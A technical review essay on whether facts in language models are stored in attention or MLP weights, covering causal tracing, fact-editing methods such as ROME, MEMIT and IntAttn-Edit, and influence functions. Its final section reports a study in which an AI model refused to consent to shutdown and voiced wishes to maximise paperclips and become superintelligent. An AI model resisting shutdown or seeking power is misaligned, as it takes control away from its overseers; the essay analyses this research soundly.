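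They applied three tests at the last subject token. The first was restoration, the basic step of causal tracing, and the second was severing, applied to the layer where each component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows the results for the four models the paper presents in most detail.

| Model | Larger early effect in restoration | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing the MLP |
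|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

In Qwen, restoration shows a larger effect for early attention than for the MLP, concentrated in the fourth layer, but severing makes the MLP look ten times as important as attention. Severing also makes attention look almost four times as important in GPT-2 XL as in Qwen, while restoration shows that attention matters more in Qwen. These discrepancies reflect the severing test's tendency to understate attention, described earlier.

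For the third test, Choe and colleagues knocked out attention or MLP outputs in five consecutive layers and measured the share of the model's top 50 output tokens that were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, this share fell substantially when they knocked out early MLPs. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table, knocking out early attention also caused a substantial fall, which agrees with the restoration results. However, this test measures whether the output is about the subject, and a model can produce words about Iron Man without answering a question about him correctly.

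The pattern varies somewhat within model families. In GPT-2 Large, restoring early attention also had a marked effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect in restoration, but knocking out its early attention reduced the share of related words. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based distilled model, both early attention and early MLPs mattered in the knockout, while the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. Otherwise, the distilled models behaved like the models they came from.

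Nobody knows why Qwen differs. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size, and none explains the pattern. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLPs of similar width and both share keys and values between heads, but restoration points to MLPs in the first and attention in the second. Training may be responsible, though the paper doesn't test this.

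### Does early attention only put names together?

Early attention also combines the pieces of a name, which could explain the Qwen results. Tokenizers split many names into several tokens. GPT-2's splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and "nea" alone doesn't identify the person, so attention has to bring in the other pieces before the model can recall facts about him. If early attention does only this, restoring it will improve recall and knocking it out will impair recall, even if its weights contain nothing about Pietro Mennea.

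There is good evidence that early attention assembles words and names. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes this as the first of four stages of inference and shows that early layers attend more to nearby tokens than later layers. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), attention from the second piece of a word to the first is strong in the first two or three layers, then falls by up to 90 percent. MLPs begin to retrieve the meaning of the whole word around layers 3 and 4.

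*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested the effect causally, using pairs of words with the same ending, such as "poor" and "error", each split into two tokens. Patching the layer 1 attention output from one word into the other closed 50.8 percent of the gap between their representations at layer 30. The same patch closed only 6.2 percent of the gap for pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat".

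Assembling names also takes some stored information. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found heads whose weights favour attention between tokens that together form a word or a two-token name. These weights hold information about which tokens belong together, but not facts about whoever has the name.

Choe and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token. If early attention mattered only for joining the pieces of a name, its large effect in Qwen should have disappeared, but it remained in both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it. The explanation also doesn't fit the models' vocabulary sizes. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, so Qwen should generally have fewer pieces to join, yet attention has the larger early effect in Qwen.

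The single-token result makes it unlikely that joining the pieces of a name fully explains the effect, but it doesn't show that early attention stores facts. Earlier tokens can't attend to the subject, so they carry no noise, and any information that the restored attention output brings back must come from the subject token's own vector. A head's weights might have retrieved a fact about the subject from that vector, or the head might have passed on a clean copy of the subject's identity, which later MLPs then used to retrieve the fact. Restoration can't distinguish the two. Name assembly could also still explain the knockout results, because the single-token check used only restoration.

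### How attention can store an association

In theory, attention can store facts about as efficiently as MLPs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a simple memory made of outer products. To store pairs of an input vector e and an output vector u, add up the matrices u eᵀ:

W = Σ u eᵀ

For a small example, take e(France) = (1, 0), e(Peru) = (0.6, 0.8), u(Paris) = (1, 0) and u(Lima) = (0, 1). Then W has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and

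W e(France) = (1, 0.6),  W e(Peru) = (0.6, 1)

When the input is France, Paris scores 1 and Lima scores 0.6. When the input is Peru, the scores are reversed. The overlap between the two inputs causes some interference, but the correct capital still scores higher. Because a memory can tolerate interference, it can hold many more associations than its vectors have dimensions. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the vectors are random, a d × d matrix can store a number of associations proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors.

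A real question contains both a subject and a relation, and attention can combine them by addition. Suppose all the vectors are now orthogonal and of length one, and W = W_O W_V stores these mappings:

- France → Paris + French
- Peru → Lima + Spanish
- capital → Paris + Lima
- language → French + Spanish

If the head gives half its attention to "France" and half to "capital", it writes

½(Paris + French) + ½(Paris + Lima) = Paris + ½ French + ½ Lima

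Paris scores highest because it is the only answer that both words support. The same matrix gets the other three facts right, without an MLP. Like a relation head in a trained model, the mapping for "capital" promotes every possible answer regardless of the subject.

Nichani and colleagues spread the mappings over many heads and prove that a one-layer transformer of this kind can answer every question correctly. If the dimensions are large enough, the number of attention parameters it needs is proportional to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Alternatively, attention can find the subject and relation and pass their sum to the MLP, which stores the facts. The number of MLP parameters then has to grow with the number of facts.

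Training also finds such solutions. One-layer models trained on 1,024 made-up facts reached nearly perfect accuracy with a large MLP and little attention, or with a small MLP and a lot of attention, although attention always had to be big enough to pick out the relevant words. These were tiny models with random embeddings and single-token names. The paper leaves open whether large models store particular facts in attention this way.

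### Models with small MLPs or none

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information deeper models can store. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, employer and four other attributes. Because they generated the facts at random, they could count the information in bits. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits.

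When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Shrinking the MLPs to a quarter of their size or removing them altogether did not change this ratio. A model without MLPs holds fewer facts in total because it has fewer parameters.

This result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that only MLPs store facts. In GPT-2, the MLPs have two thirds of the weights in a block, and at a quarter of their size they would have one third. If only the MLPs stored facts, at a fixed number of bits per weight, shrinking them this much should have halved the ratio of stored bits to total parameters. Later work gives different values for that ratio (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter), but the argument depends only on the ratio staying the same when the MLPs shrink.

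A model trained without MLPs has to put its facts in attention or the embeddings, but a model with full-size MLPs might use its attention weights differently. Allen-Zhu and Li still think it unlikely that MLPs alone store knowledge in ordinary models. They mention, without giving figures, that removing the last layer of a model near its knowledge capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They infer that facts are spread across layers in a complex way.

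MLPs have a clearer advantage for rarer facts. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, removing the MLPs lowered the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them to a quarter of their size still made almost no difference. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar evidence for exact passages of text, using 160-million-parameter models trained further with either the attention weights or the MLP weights frozen. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, models with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens of it on average, about 80 percent as many as fully trainable models. The paper concludes that MLPs are necessary for this kind of memorisation, while attention learned from ordinary text can largely be reused. But the MLPs had twice as many weights as attention in these models, and memorising a passage word for word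 isn't the same as learning a fact.

### MLPs built to store facts

Researchers have also studied the question by building MLPs that store a chosen set of facts and placing them in a transformer. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, put a frozen fact-storing MLP into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model to answer questions with it. Garcia and colleagues' 2026 construction, described earlier, follows this work and comes from an overlapping team.

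The researchers couldn't assume that the transformer would use the MLP, because it might memorise the facts in its attention weights instead. So they tested each trained model by replacing its MLP with one that stored different facts and checking whether the answers changed to match. They found a set of modifications that made this work for more than 99 percent of facts. One was to fix attention's value and output matrices to the identity, which lets attention select and average vectors but prevents those matrices from storing associations. They also removed the residual connections. This shows that an MLP can store the facts when the model is designed this way.

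Dugan and colleagues also found that the MLPs with the highest capacity tended to be the most sensitive to small changes in their input, and that transformers retrieved a smaller share of the facts stored in them. This sensitivity is a problem because attention's queries are noisy. Garcia and colleagues' best formula still needs about six to ten times as many parameters as an MLP trained in the ordinary way, so trained MLPs must store facts more efficiently. Both studies use single-layer transformers, and neither tests whether pretrained language models divide the work between attention and MLPs in this way.

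### How far the claim holds

It is reasonable to say that MLPs are mainly responsible for building up information about a subject in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But it goes too far to say that the facts are stored only in MLPs, given the mappings in the attention heads' weights. Most LLaMA models resemble GPT in the mediation tests, but Choe and colleagues' experiments don't show what the LLaMA models' attention weights store. In Qwen2.5 models, early attention plays at least a large part in mediating recall, but there is too little evidence on storage to favour either kind of layer.

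Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for editing facts in Qwen models target attention more than MLPs. They may be right, but tracing was a poor predictor of whether edits succeeded in GPT-J, so the recommendation needs support from experiments that edit attention and measure the result.

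## Does editing facts work better when attention is edited too?

Editing attention together with the MLPs gave better results in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, usually by a few percentage points over the closest MLP-only method. This is useful for choosing an editing method, but it is much weaker evidence that attention stored the facts, because an edit can work in a part of the model that never held the original fact.

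### The standard edit

The standard edit follows ROME in treating an MLP's output matrix W as a memory whose keys are the vectors of neuron activations that enter W. *MuEdit* (2026) still treats W this way, including in gated MLPs, where only the calculation of the key differs.

Let the columns of K₀ be keys whose outputs should stay the same. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, and the columns of V₁ the outputs we want for them. The edit adds a matrix Δ to W. This changes the old outputs by ΔK₀. If R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the wanted and the current outputs, the new outputs miss their targets by ΔK₁ − R. The editor looks for the Δ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

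‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔK₀K₀ᵀ + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0

and solving for Δ, with C = K₀K₀ᵀ, gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) derived this update for MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Like ROME, MEMIT estimates C from a sample of text, but it also multiplies the estimate by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects the old outputs more.

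In a small example of the formula, keys and outputs have two entries each and W is the identity matrix, so each key's output is the key itself. We want to preserve the outputs for the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The new fact has the key (1, 1). Its output is currently (1, 1), and we want it to be (1, 6).

Only the bottom row of W has to change. Adding (a, b) to it shifts the second entry of the output by 2a for the key (2, 0), by b for the key (0, 1) and by a + b for the new key, where we want a shift of 5. Adding (2.5, 2.5) would achieve that but shift the two old outputs by 5 and 2.5, for a total squared error of 31.25. Adding (1, 4) also achieves it and shifts them by 2 and 4, for a total squared error of 20, which is the smallest possible if the new output has to be exactly right. The second edit changes the row's first entry less because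 the old keys are larger in that position.

### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit hold fixed

The three editors answer this problem differently.

| Editor | Holds exactly | Minimises | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | The new fact's output | Disturbance of old outputs | (1, 4) |
| MEMIT | Neither | Disturbance of old outputs plus error on new facts | (0.56, 2.22) |
| AlphaEdit | Old outputs, for the sampled keys | Error on new facts plus the size of the change | (0, 2.5), without the key (0, 1) |

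MEMIT brings the new output to 3.78 instead of the target of 6, but it changes the old outputs much less than ROME does. AlphaEdit changes W only in directions that the old keys don't use. In two dimensions, the two old keys leave no such direction, so AlphaEdit could change nothing. If we drop the key (0, 1), AlphaEdit can use the second entry without changing the output for (2, 0). It gets only halfway to the target because it also penalises large changes. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves more directions for edits.

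Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective, but ROME treats the new fact as a strict constraint and MEMIT treats it as a penalty. The difference hardly matters for single edits. When they edited 1,000 facts one at a time in a single layer, both methods scored 92.3 overall on GPT-J, and on Llama 2 7B ROME scored 91.7 and MEMIT 90.9.

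MEMIT's practical advantage is that it can insert thousands of facts together and spread them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for a residual-stream vector at the last subject token, after layer 8, that makes the model give the new answer. Then it edits the MLPs layer by layer, from the lowest up, so that each closes an equal share of the remaining gap to that vector. Meng and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave 96.7 percent of the new answers, compared with 21.0 percent when they applied ROME to the same facts one by one.

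*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for long sequences of edits, with a term that protects earlier ones. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, against 65.7 percent with MEMIT. However, the method's guarantee about old outputs covers only one matrix and the keys in the sample. The score on questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, still fell from 89.5 to 67.9.

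All three methods leave the attention weights and the matrices that compute the MLP's keys unchanged. MEMIT's derivation relies on the assumption that training made W the best least-squares memory for the old facts. A successful edit doesn't test this assumption, because the formula only keeps the old outputs as they are, whatever they encode.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Causal tracing guided the choice of layers for ROME and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predict which MLP layer is best for editing a given fact. By itself, the tracing effect explained 1.6 percent of the variance in ROME's success.

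That figure is weak evidence because ROME succeeded at nearly every layer except the last. Most of the variation in its success was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they tried all four methods on five tasks. These included inserting a false fact, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and making the model produce the right answer even though noise had corrupted the subject. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance in success on average, leaving much still unexplained. Tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Their link to editing success was strongest in the task with the corrupted subject, which is the one most like tracing.

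Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a fact and training happens to use some of them, so an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. Even if tracing correctly finds the layers that store a fact, they aren't necessarily the best layers to edit. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

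All of these experiments compared MLP layers with one another, so they leave open whether tracing can help to choose between MLPs and attention. In an early attempt to edit attention, the developers of ROME fine-tuned the query, key and value projections of a late attention layer in GPT-2 XL, in the region where tracing had found attention's largest effect. The edited model repeated that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given the original prompt, but failed to use the new fact when the wording changed. Hase and colleagues mention such experiments as a reason to prefer MLP weights. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair to attention, because it compared limited fine-tuning with ROME's formula for editing MLP weights and left attention's output projection unchanged.

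### The same formula applied to attention

Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison with their method IntAttn-Edit. They traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found the familiar MLP effect in the middle layers at the last subject token. Attention had a strong effect in about the first five layers, at the middle and last subject tokens. They then used the formula above to compute an update for attention's output projection as well.

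A balancing factor α sets how much of each update the method applies:

W_MLP′ = W_MLP + (1 − α)Δ_MLP,  W_O′ = W_O + αΔ_O

The value of α was attention's share of the total tracing effect, summed over all layers and measured by logit difference. It was 0.3 for Qwen and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. The edits changed the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of both models, and attention in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen and 3 to 6 of Mistral.

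The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when 100, 300 or 500 facts were inserted at once. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, and WikiData counterfact is a set of false facts to insert.

| Benchmark and model | Editor | 100 facts | 300 facts | 500 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | IntAttn-Edit | 97.0 | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| | MEMIT | 95.4 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 96.9 | 95.0 | 86.9 |
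| ZsRE, Mistral-7B | IntAttn-Edit | 92.7 | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| | MEMIT | 91.7 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 85.1 | 73.2 | 57.5 |
| WikiData, Mistral-7B | IntAttn-Edit | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| | MEMIT | 90.2 | 78.9 | 72.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 48.6 | 38.7 |

The best comparison is with MEMIT, because it applies the same formula to MLPs alone. Joint editing beat it by 1.0 to 5.7 points in these tests and preserved the model's answers to unrelated questions slightly better. But AlphaEdit beat joint editing with 300 ZsRE facts in Qwen, and joint editing came second on WikiData with 100 facts in the same model. I would put little weight on joint editing's huge margins over AlphaEdit in Mistral, because AlphaEdit did so well on Llama 3 in its developers' own tests.

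Liu and colleagues also varied α on ZsRE. Edit success and accuracy on questions related to the edited facts were both highest at moderate values. Giving attention a larger share slightly improved fluency and the preservation of unrelated answers, but made the edits less successful. Raising α enlarges the change to attention and shrinks the change to the MLPs at the same time, so we can't tell from these results which of the two helps.

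*Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) combined MEMIT with changes to attention before Liu and colleagues presented joint editing as new. In its Catalan experiments, every variant that also edited attention beat MEMIT on all six reported scores.

*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes attention into account without editing its weights. The method adjusts the outputs of both attention and the MLP to find values that produce the new answer, then discards the attention part and updates only the MLP. Compared with the best earlier method, this improved a combined measure of success on the edited prompts and their paraphrases by 3.3 percent on CounterFact and 0.4 percent on ZsRE. At least some of the benefit of considering attention therefore doesn't require editing it.

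Li and colleagues did not edit attention's weights because they think these mostly hold general patterns for extracting knowledge, plus a small amount of factual knowledge. Their evidence is that, across 1,209 facts in GPT-J, the MLPs' effect on the last token's vector stabilized after layer 15, while attention kept changing the vector. This is consistent with attention extracting knowledge, but how much activations change from layer to layer is weak evidence about what the weights store.

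### Edits that fail when the question is about the relation

If attention holds part of a fact, editing only the MLP layers might leave that part unchanged. Cases where such edits fail are therefore a good place to look for evidence that attention stores facts.

*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested edits that start from the relation. Suppose we want to change Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila. The usual edit changes the model's answer to "What is the twin city of Lyon?" A relation edit makes the model complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". Logically, both should teach the model the same fact.

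With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the usual edits made the new object more likely than the old one in 99.9 percent of cases. Relation edits also worked almost perfectly on their own prompts. But when the researchers then asked for the object, the new one was more likely in only 27.9 percent of cases, and in 31.0 percent for GPT-J.

To find out why editing methods fail on relations, Wei and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with noise on the words for the relation. Attention in the middle layers had a clear effect at the last of these words, and severing attention in layers 10 to 20 made a marked difference. They conclude that attention layers store knowledge about relations and that editing methods fail because they don't change these layers. Since the severing test tends to understate attention's role, this is fairly good evidence that attention mediates information about the relation.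 It doesn't show that attention layers store that information, and Wei and colleagues didn't test whether editing attention would fix the problem.

Another, simpler explanation is that the relation edit optimises the MLP's output to make the model say "twin city", and nothing in that objective makes it say "Manila" when the question is reversed. An attention edit with the same objective could fail for the same reason.

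### Old answers that come back

Some edits also fail on prompts very close to the ones they were made for. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one after certain prefixes. The prefixes they used were a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of the old answer, or a question that contains it. For example, after an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president, the prefix might be "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

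In Llama 3 8B, repeating the old answer brought it back in 68 percent of AlphaEdit's cases, 62 percent of ROME's and 40 percent of MEMIT's. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set only from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or an older method called MEND. They do show, however, that an editing method can score almost perfectly on standard tests and still make edits that are easy to reverse.

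Xie and colleagues compared each layer's input and output at the end of the prompt. The old answer was less probable in the MLPs' outputs than in their inputs, but in some late attention layers it was much more probable in the output. They then set the outputs of the heads most responsible for this increase to zero. For ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, this lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised that of the new answer from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. Across three models and two editors, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, but it always remained more likely than the new one. The late heads are therefore responsible for part of the reversal, but much of it remains without them.

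To look for the old fact in the weights, Xie and colleagues split each attention head's output projection into separate directions. In several heads, the most important directions corresponded to the old answer far more often than to the new one. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, removing the top 10 percent of them lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 percent. They interpret this as a sign that attention encodes the old knowledge.

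I don't think the experiment supports that reading, because all three prefixes contain or describe the old answer. A head that copies names from earlier in the prompt would also write "Biden" into the stream, using some of its output directions. Zeroing the head or removing those directions would then weaken the old answer even if the head's weights held no fact about the presidency. Putting a different wrong answer in the prefix, such as "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?", could test this. If the model then answered "Angela Merkel" about as often as it had answered "Biden", copying would explain the result. If the old answer came back much more easily than other wrong answers, some trace of the original fact must have survived the edit, in attention or elsewhere.

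### Did attention store the fact, or just help to change it?

Joint editing could beat MEMIT because it updates a part of the fact that attention stored, or because it has more places to put the change. In a model with Llama 3 8B's dimensions, editing four attention output projections as well as five MLP output matrices increases the number of editable weights by 23 percent. The number of weights probably doesn't limit the editor at 500 facts, since a matrix with 14,336 inputs can fit 500 independent keys exactly. But spreading a change over more matrices lets each one change less, which should do less damage to other facts. Meng and colleagues spread MEMIT's edits over several MLP layers for this reason. Gupta and colleagues found that spreading helped with very large batches in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but not in Llama 2 7B.

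Editing attention might also help by changing the MLPs' keys, since early attention helps combine the parts of the subject's name. Such an edit could make the vector for "Lyon" more distinct from those of other cities, so that the MLP edit interferes less with them. Attention would then improve the edit without having stored anything about twin cities.

The benchmark scores don't clearly support one explanation. If the gain came from facts stored in attention, and tracing measured how much attention stores, joint editing should help Qwen more than Mistral. On ZsRE, the average gain over MEMIT was 1.7 points in Qwen and 2.4 in Mistral. But MEMIT left fewer failures in Qwen, and joint editing removed about 23 percent of them, compared with 17 percent in Mistral.

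An MLP-only editor can do badly even when it is working on the right component, so poor results don't have to mean that attention holds the rest of the fact. In transformers built to keep their facts in an MLP, Garcia and colleagues changed 10 percent of the facts by replacing the whole MLP with one that stored the new set. This worked almost perfectly, while earlier editors' scores fell to as low as about 30 percent.

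A useful control would compare joint editing with editing extra MLP layers, changing the same number of weights by the same overall amount. The extra layers should include layers 2 and 3, which joint editing changes in Qwen but MEMIT does not. Another comparison should edit attention layers where tracing found little effect. This matters because in Wang and Veitch's experiment, random heads often did as well as the selected ones once the edits were optimised. A fair test of joint editing would likewise require tuning α and the strength of the update separately for each set of layers.

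If joint editing still worked better, that would show that those attention layers are good places to make a change. To find out whether they had stored the old fact, researchers would also need to measure how much of it survives, using prompts that bring out the old answer without mentioning it. If they had, joint edits should leave less of the old fact behind than MLP edits of the same size. Researchers would also need to consider which layers to edit, because Liu and colleagues edited attention near the bottom of the network, whereas the heads that Xie and colleagues connected with returning answers in Llama 3 8B are near the top, in layers 23 to 31.

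## What does tracing behaviour to training data lose when attention weights are left out?

Tracing that leaves out attention weights misses every effect a training example has through them. In the most direct measurement so far, on a very small model and ordinary text, leaving them out made the ranking of training examples clearly less accurate. The size of the loss is unknown for answers that involve values, such as a model's objection to being shut down. An Anthropic study that drew conclusions about such answers scored only MLP weights.

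### Influence functions

Researchers who edit a model change its weights and observe the effect on its output. Data attribution starts with an output and traces it back to the training passages that shaped the weights. One could do this by adding or removing a passage, retraining the model and comparing the outputs, but retraining a large model takes far too much compute. Influence functions instead use the trained weights to estimate how the output would change.

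Let θ be the weights that minimise the average training loss, and give one passage m a small extra weight ε. At the old minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero, so the passage's own gradient ∇L pushes the weights away from it. They settle where the two forces balance. For a small shift Δθ, this gives

HΔθ = −ε∇L,  so  Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the training loss curves around θ. The query is a prompt together with a completion, and f is the log-probability of that completion. A shift Δθ changes f by about ∇f · Δθ. If q = ∇f and r = −∇L, dividing by ε gives

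Influence(m) = qᵀH⁻¹r

The query gradient q is the direction in weight space that makes the completion more likely, and the training gradient r is the direction that makes the passage more likely. The score is high when the two point in similar directions. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ emphasizes directions in which the loss is flat, because the weights can move further along them without harming the model's predictions on the rest of the training data.

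Real language models don't sit at a unique minimum, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* replaces H with a related matrix G that has no negative curvature, and adds a damping term λ. The score then estimates the effect of nudging the finished model towards a passage while keeping its weights and other predictions nearly the same. This addresses storage more directly than patching does, because it concerns the weights that a passage would change. But it can't describe changes that need several weight matrices to develop together. The study's example is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Adding attention weights to the score wouldn't let it describe such changes.

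### How EK-FAC makes this affordable

The matrix G has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids building the full matrix by approximating it in four steps.

1. It treats the weight matrices as independent of each other, and keeps only the blocks of G that relate weights within the same matrix.
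2. For a matrix W, the gradient at one token is the product s aᵀ, where a is the vector that enters W and s is the gradient at its output. EK-FAC averages a aᵀ and s sᵀ separately, as if a and s varied independently. This replaces one enormous block with two small matrices.
3. It computes the eigenvectors of both small matrices. Pairing each eigenvector of one with each eigenvector of the other gives a new set of axes for the gradients of W.
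4. It measures the average squared gradient along each axis, using next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. To apply the inverse, it rotates the query gradient onto these axes, divides each entry by the measured value plus λ, and rotates the result back.

One MLP output matrix in Llama 3 8B has 58.7 million weights, so its full block would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block with 281 million numbers.

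These steps don't require W to belong to an MLP. Attention's query, key, value and output projections also multiply a vector by a matrix, and *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* applies EK-FAC to all four. With square attention matrices and an MLP four times as wide as the residual stream, EK-FAC's extra storage is 3 times the size of the attention weights, compared with 5.25 times the size of the MLP weights. Adding attention would therefore increase the extra storage by only 29 percent. The independence assumption in step 1 is a better reason for caution than storage, because query and key projections affect the attention scores only through their product, and EK-FAC ignores how a change in one alters the effect of the other.

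### What disappears from the sum

Because EK-FAC treats the matrices as independent, the score is a sum with one term for each of them. If G_W is the block for matrix W with the damping included, then

Influence(m) = Σ(W) q_Wᵀ G_W⁻¹ r_W = (MLP terms) + (attention terms)

An MLP-only score sets the attention terms to zero and leaves the MLP terms unchanged, although with the full curvature matrix, leaving out attention would generally change the MLP terms too. The attention layers still run, so the MLP gradients depend on the information that attention has moved to each token. The MLP-only score estimates the effect a passage would have if the attention weights were frozen.

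Leaving out attention weights can change which training passage ranks as most influential. Suppose a model has one MLP weight and one attention weight, and there are two training passages, A and B. For each weight, a passage's influence score includes a term equal to the query gradient times the passage's gradient, divided by the curvature.

| Weight | Query gradient | Curvature | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Term for A | Term for B |
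|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | 2 | 3 |

Using the MLP weight alone, A has more influence than B, by 3 to 2. With both weights, B wins by 3 to 2.

If attention had added the same amount to both passages' scores, leaving it out would not have changed their order. The effect on the ranking therefore depends on how much the attention terms vary between passages, and whether they vary in the same way as the MLP terms. Attention's average share of the influence is a poor guide to this effect.

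### Why did the model object to being shut down?

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* raised this to 52 billion. The researchers calculated influence using only the MLP weights. They compared four pretrained language models, the smallest with 810 million parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for most experiments.

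One query came from a conversation in which a user told an AI assistant that its experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and said it would prefer to continue existing and learning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Another influential passage was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In the smallest model, the top passages, including one about coalition politics in Israel, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning.

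In two other queries, the assistant planned to make as many paperclips as possible and said it wanted to become superintelligent. For these, the largest model's top passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was imitating examples and descriptions from its training data at an abstract level. They considered this weak evidence that the answers did not come from sophisticated planning.

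The researchers' argument relies both on finding many passages with similar themes and on finding none about complex plans. The MLP-only restriction is a bigger problem for the second finding. A passage with a high MLP score would lose its place only if its attention term was low enough to cancel much of that score. But a passage with a modest MLP term and a large attention term would never have appeared near the top. The researchers also caution that a model might learn planning from so many passages that none stands out. They analysed pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant, so their results are better evidence of how such answers became possible before fine-tuning than of why the fine-tuned assistant gave them.

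The same asymmetry affects their best-known negative result. They invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various sentences would help a model to complete it with the name. Reworded sentences helped as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and removing the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the model seemed to learn nothing about the relation from the reversed sentence. However, these scores covered only MLP weights, and the reversed sentence could still have had a large influence through the attention weights. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, but ROME too changes only MLP weights, so its results don't show whether attention weights learn the relation.

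One of the study's experiments shows how much a ranking can depend on which weights are used. The researchers took the 10,000 highest-scoring passages for the query about superintelligence and scored them again using only a third of the MLP layers at a time. With the upper third, the top passage was a text about "learning organizations" that shares the phrase "survive and thrive" with the answer. With the middle third, it was an article about why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off, and with the lower third, it was an article about fake video. The researchers warn that scoring only the final layer, as much earlier work did, is likely to miss important patterns. The same concern is a good argument against leaving out attention weights at every depth.

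### Reasons about facts, queries about values

The study scored only MLP weights partly because of Meng and colleagues' work on facts. That work is relevant to a query such as "Water is composed of", which the model completes with "hydrogen and oxygen". It doesn't support leaving out attention for the queries about shutdown, paperclips or superintelligence, which concern dispositions. MLPs also have more parameters than attention does, which matters for any query but doesn't show that attention can be ignored.

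Even for facts, the influence results only loosely match those of Meng and colleagues, who traced recall to middle MLP layers. The influence on simple factual completions was concentrated in the upper layers. Both results can be right, since the layers that mediate recall can differ from those that store the fact. But in that case, we can't use tracing to decide which weights an influence score can safely leave out.

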